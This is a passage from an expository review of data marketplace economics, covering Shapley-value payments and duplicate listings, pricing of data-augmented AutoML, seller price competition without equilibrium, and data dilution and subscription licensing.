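A can raise its share by listing its data twice under different names. The market then divides the 10 points equally among three identical datasets, so A gets 6.7 points and B's share falls to 3.3, although the buyer's model is no better. With nine listings, A would get 9 points. B's best response is to copy too, which gives the market more datasets to test but no new information.

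The paper's correction measures how similar each pair of datasets is, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. It multiplies each dataset's Shapley value by

exp(−λ × sum of its similarities to all the other datasets).

With λ = log 2, every identical dataset elsewhere in the market halves the payment. The penalty has to be this strong because, when many sellers hold the same data, a seller can almost double their share by listing it twice. The table assumes that C's records are unrelated to the others.

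| Points paid for | A | B | C | Not paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, everyone honest | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley, A lists twice | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Corrected, everyone honest | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Corrected, A lists twice | 1.7 | 0.8 | 6 | 7.5 |

Copying is no longer profitable, but A and B each lose half their income even when both are honest. If A copies anyway, B loses two-thirds of its remaining income.

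The penalty also grows with the number of sellers. Suppose 20 shops sell visitor counts, and any two shops' counts have a similarity of 0.3 because all shops are busy on Saturdays. The similarities add up to 5.7 for each shop, so each would receive about 2% of its Shapley value. If the marketplace keeps the rest, it earns more when it rates datasets as more similar.

A seller may also be able to disguise a copy. If A lists the copy as hourly changes instead of hourly counts, it carries almost the same information but may look quite different. If the copy's similarity to the originals is only 0.2, A would receive about 4 points in total, compared with 2.5 for being honest.

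No other formula can avoid this loss of income entirely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule that pays identical datasets equally can both pay out all the revenue and make copying unprofitable. If two sellers have identical data and all the revenue is paid out, each gets half. If one of them then lists a second copy, each of the three listings gets a third, so that seller gets two-thirds. A market that checks identities could merge one seller's listings, but the seller could still list the copy through a friend.

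### One price, a visible task and many training runs

The market charges one price for all datasets because the computing time needed to learn a separate price for each would grow exponentially with the number of datasets. A single price can lose a lot of revenue. Suppose one buyer values a point at $150 and can use only dataset 1, another values a point at $60 and can use only dataset 2, and each would gain 4 points. With the straight-line degradation above, the best single price earns $348 from the two buyers, while separate prices would earn $420. If the market also refused low bids, separate prices would earn $840.

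Buyers also have to reveal their task, and what a hedge fund is trying to predict may be its most valuable secret. The proof of honest bidding assumes that buyers don't alter their task. A buyer with yes-or-no labels could replace half of its test labels with coin flips. No model can predict those, so the measured gain would fall from 4 points to about 2 and the payment from $200 to about $100, while the predictions would be just as good. The market would need test labels that the buyer can't alter, such as publicly reported outcomes.

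Computing is probably the biggest obstacle. Calculating one payment requires an estimate of what the buyer would have gained at lower bids, so the market must train on data degraded to several levels. Dividing the payment among sellers takes far more computing. With 20 sellers, the paper's very cautious guarantee requires about 1.5 million random orders to bring every Shapley value within half a point with 95% confidence. Even the 64 orders used in an earlier section could take 1,218 training runs per buyer. At $5 a run, the market would spend about $6,000 to divide $200. The paper suggests calculating the shares offline, which would spare the buyer the wait but wouldn't reduce the cost of the runs. The design therefore suits small forecasting models that train in a fraction of a second but is far too expensive for large language models.

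### Selling the improved model at posted prices

*Optimal Pricing for Data-Augmented AutoML Marketplaces* (Han, Light and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design that doesn't use bids. The platform extends AutoML services, which search automatically for a good model for a customer's data, by also searching a large collection of outside datasets for columns that improve the model. It posts a price for each level of model quality in advance, the same for every buyer. The buyer uploads its data and sees the latest model's score at regular intervals, such as every five minutes. The buyer can stop at any time and either buy one of the models found so far or leave, paying a small charge for computing in both cases.

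A buyer has to decide when to stop searching for a better model. Suppose a model that is 85% accurate costs $300 and one that is 90% accurate costs $700, and the search has just reached 85%. A large firm that values the models at $600 and $1,500 would gain $300 from the first and $800 from the second. If another five minutes of searching has a 20% chance of reaching 90%, it is worth $100 to the firm (20% of the extra $500), probably far more than the computing charge. A small firm that values the models at $500 and $800 would gain $200 from the first and only $100 from the second, so it stops.

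The platform can learn its mix of buyers from these choices. Suppose it estimates that half its buyers are small, and it expects small buyers to stop at this point 80% of the time and large buyers 20% of the time. When a buyer stops, the probability that the buyer is small rises from 50% to 80%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the platform then raises its estimate of the share of small buyers from 50% to 53%. Han and colleagues show that the estimates approach the true mix if different types of buyer behave differently, and that small errors in the estimated mix reduce revenue only slightly.

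The platform chooses prices by solving an optimisation problem using records of past searches. If no buyer would pay more than $1,000 and computing charges are negligible, then by the theorem the platform needs about 600 recorded searches to come within $50 a buyer of the best prices, with 90% confidence. This number doesn't rise with the number of quality levels, even though more levels give the platform more ways to fit its prices to chance results. A platform should check its prices on new searches.

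Han and colleagues tested the platform on 1,000 prediction tasks, such as forecasting schools' exam results, with 69,000 datasets from New York City's open data. At each step, the platform trained one model on one promising addition and used a bandit method to learn which kinds of model worked best. On classification tasks, its average score was above 0.85, against just above 0.7 for the next-best method and about 0.55 for a search over models alone. This is good evidence that outside data can help ordinary prediction tasks. But all of that data is free to download, so a buyer would be paying for the search.

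The evidence on prices is weaker because the buyers' values were simulated. In a test on school data, the computed prices captured about 85% of the total value that buyers could have gained, compared with less than 80% for simpler pricing methods. The method still captured most of the value with new buyers who could choose only from a random selection of the models.

Posted prices remove the incentive to underbid, but a buyer could still lower its price by corrupting its test labels. The price also depends on the model's final accuracy, so a buyer whose own model is already 88% accurate faces the same price for reaching 90% as one starting from 60%. The method sets only what buyers pay, so the platform would still need a way to divide the revenue among sellers that they can't exploit by copying data.

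### When sellers set their own prices

On many marketplaces, sellers choose their own prices and compete. Economists expect such prices to settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, show that with data there may be no such point. (The same team worked out the rising prices in the previous section.)

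Price competition works differently for data than for ordinary goods because data can be copied. At the price where demand equals supply, a steel producer sells all its steel, so it gains nothing by undercutting a rival. A data seller never runs out, so it can win every customer at once by undercutting its rivals.

For example, four small buyers have $1,000 each and a large buyer has $4,000. Each buyer buys the data that gives it the most value per dollar until its money runs out, and can buy part of a dataset. The small buyers value dataset 1 four times as much as dataset 2, and the large buyer wants only dataset 1. Each seller charges a uniform price per record, so half the records cost half as much as the full set.

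| What has just happened | Full price of dataset 1 | Full price of dataset 2 | Seller 1 earns | Seller 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 is the better value | $3,900 | $1,000 | $7,900 | $0 |
| Seller 2 undercuts | $3,900 | $970 | $4,020 | $3,880 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | $3,870 | $970 | $7,870 | $0 |
| After many more cuts | $1,970 | $490 | $4,010 | $1,960 |
| Seller 1 stops cutting and charges the large buyer $4,000 | $4,000 | $490 | $6,040 | $1,960 |
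| Seller 2 raises its price too | $4,000 | $990 | $4,040 | $3,960 |

Sellers then start cutting their prices again. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that in some markets of this kind, whatever uniform prices the two sellers set, one of them could raise its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price.

Allowing the price per record to rise with quantity helps, but doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Suppose two small buyers have $1,000 each, a large one has $4,000, and all of them value two sellers' datasets equally. Whatever rising prices one seller posts, the other can respond with prices that earn it more than $3,000, half of the buyers' total money. The sellers can't both earn more than half, so at least one can always earn more by changing its prices.

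Rising prices do restore a looser kind of stability. There is always a set of rising prices at which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a uniform price. To prove this, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues first let each seller pick a uniform price at random and show that some set of random choices is stable on average. They then turn the probabilities into shares of records. A seller that would have charged $1 a record with 40% probability and $2 with 60% instead sells 40% of its records at $1 and the rest at $2. This earns at least half as much as the random price would have on average.

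*When data doesn’t play by the rules* (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2026) overstates the result by describing it as a guaranteed stable equilibrium. A seller might still gain 90% by switching to a uniform price, or more by switching to a different rising price. But the best rising price is computationally hard to find, so sellers may not manage to.

Prices settled in simulations where 5 to 25 sellers offered news headlines to 5 to 20 buyers, who used them to predict stock movements. The sellers adjusted their prices a little in each round, and within 137 rounds no seller could gain by switching to a uniform price. Most ended up with one or two price levels. But all the simulated buyers had the same budget, and the proofs of instability rely on a mix of small and large budgets. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about markets where a few rich laboratories buy alongside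 many small firms.

### Buyers who compete, and sellers' market power

Buyers may also compete with one another. *A Marketplace for Data* assumes that each buyer cares only about its own accuracy, and acknowledges that this leaves out cases such as a hedge fund that would pay extra to be the only one with a dataset.

Rivalry also gives buyers a reason to bid more than their true value. In the payment example, the buyer who values a point at $150 pays $200 whether it bids $150 or $200. But the higher bid adds more weight to high prices, so its rivals are more likely to face a high price and get degraded data. Even if the market had drawn a price of $200, overbidding would cost the buyer only $25.

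Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) argue in *Data Sales and Data Dilution* that even a seller with no competitors may have little market power, because it can't commit to limiting its future sales. A promise not to sell the same data again is hard to enforce, since the seller could rename the dataset, combine its columns or add a little noise.

Suppose 1,000 firms compete, and a dataset is worth $1,000 a year to the first firm that has it. Its value to each owner falls steadily to zero as the other firms get it. A dollar next year is worth 96 cents today. If the seller could promise to stop at 500 copies, each buyer would earn $500 a year from the data and pay $12,500 for permanent use, for a total of $6.25 million.

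Without that promise, buyers know the seller will sell more copies later. In the equilibrium that Liu and colleagues derive, the seller sells to a sixth of the remaining firms each year, and the price falls by a sixth. The first 167 buyers pay about $4,170 each. The present value of all the sales is about $2.1 million, a third of what the seller would have earned with the promise.

A subscription can solve the problem if old data becomes useless after a year and buyers must pay again for the update. The seller then has no reason to flood the market, because that would lower this year's price on every copy. The seller serves 500 firms at $500 each year, and that revenue is worth $6.25 million today. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subscriptions as a sign of market power. The usual measure, the markup of price over the cost of one more unit, doesn't work here because copying data costs almost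 nothing. They also argue that subscriptions are often better for consumers, because a seller that expects more revenue invests more in the quality of its data.

To test this, they collected 3,683 products from Datarade, a large online data marketplace. Of these, 46% offered a one-off purchase, 38% a yearly licence, 28% a monthly licence and 37% payment by use, with some offering more than one option. The model predicts that sellers short of cash will prefer one-off sales, which bring in money sooner. Consistent with this, sellers with two rounds of venture funding were about 5 percentage points less likely than those with one to offer a one-off purchase, and 7.5 points more likely to offer a yearly licence. As the model also predicts, one-off sales were more common for data that seemed to go out of date quickly, and licences were more common for data with more potential buyers.

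Liu and colleagues say that these results don't establish cause and effect. Better-funded companies may simply have the staff and billing systems to run subscriptions, and funding explains only about 1% of the variation in how sellers charge. Datarade's most common products are also business contacts and company records, which clearly lose value when competitors use them too. It is not known whether text or images for training lose value as quickly.

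Subscriptions may also protect sellers of training data less well. In the model, they restore the seller's full revenue only when old data becomes worthless, which is roughly true of a news feed. A laboratory that has trained an AI model on an archive of books keeps most of the benefit after its licence ends, unless the contract requires it to retire that AI model.
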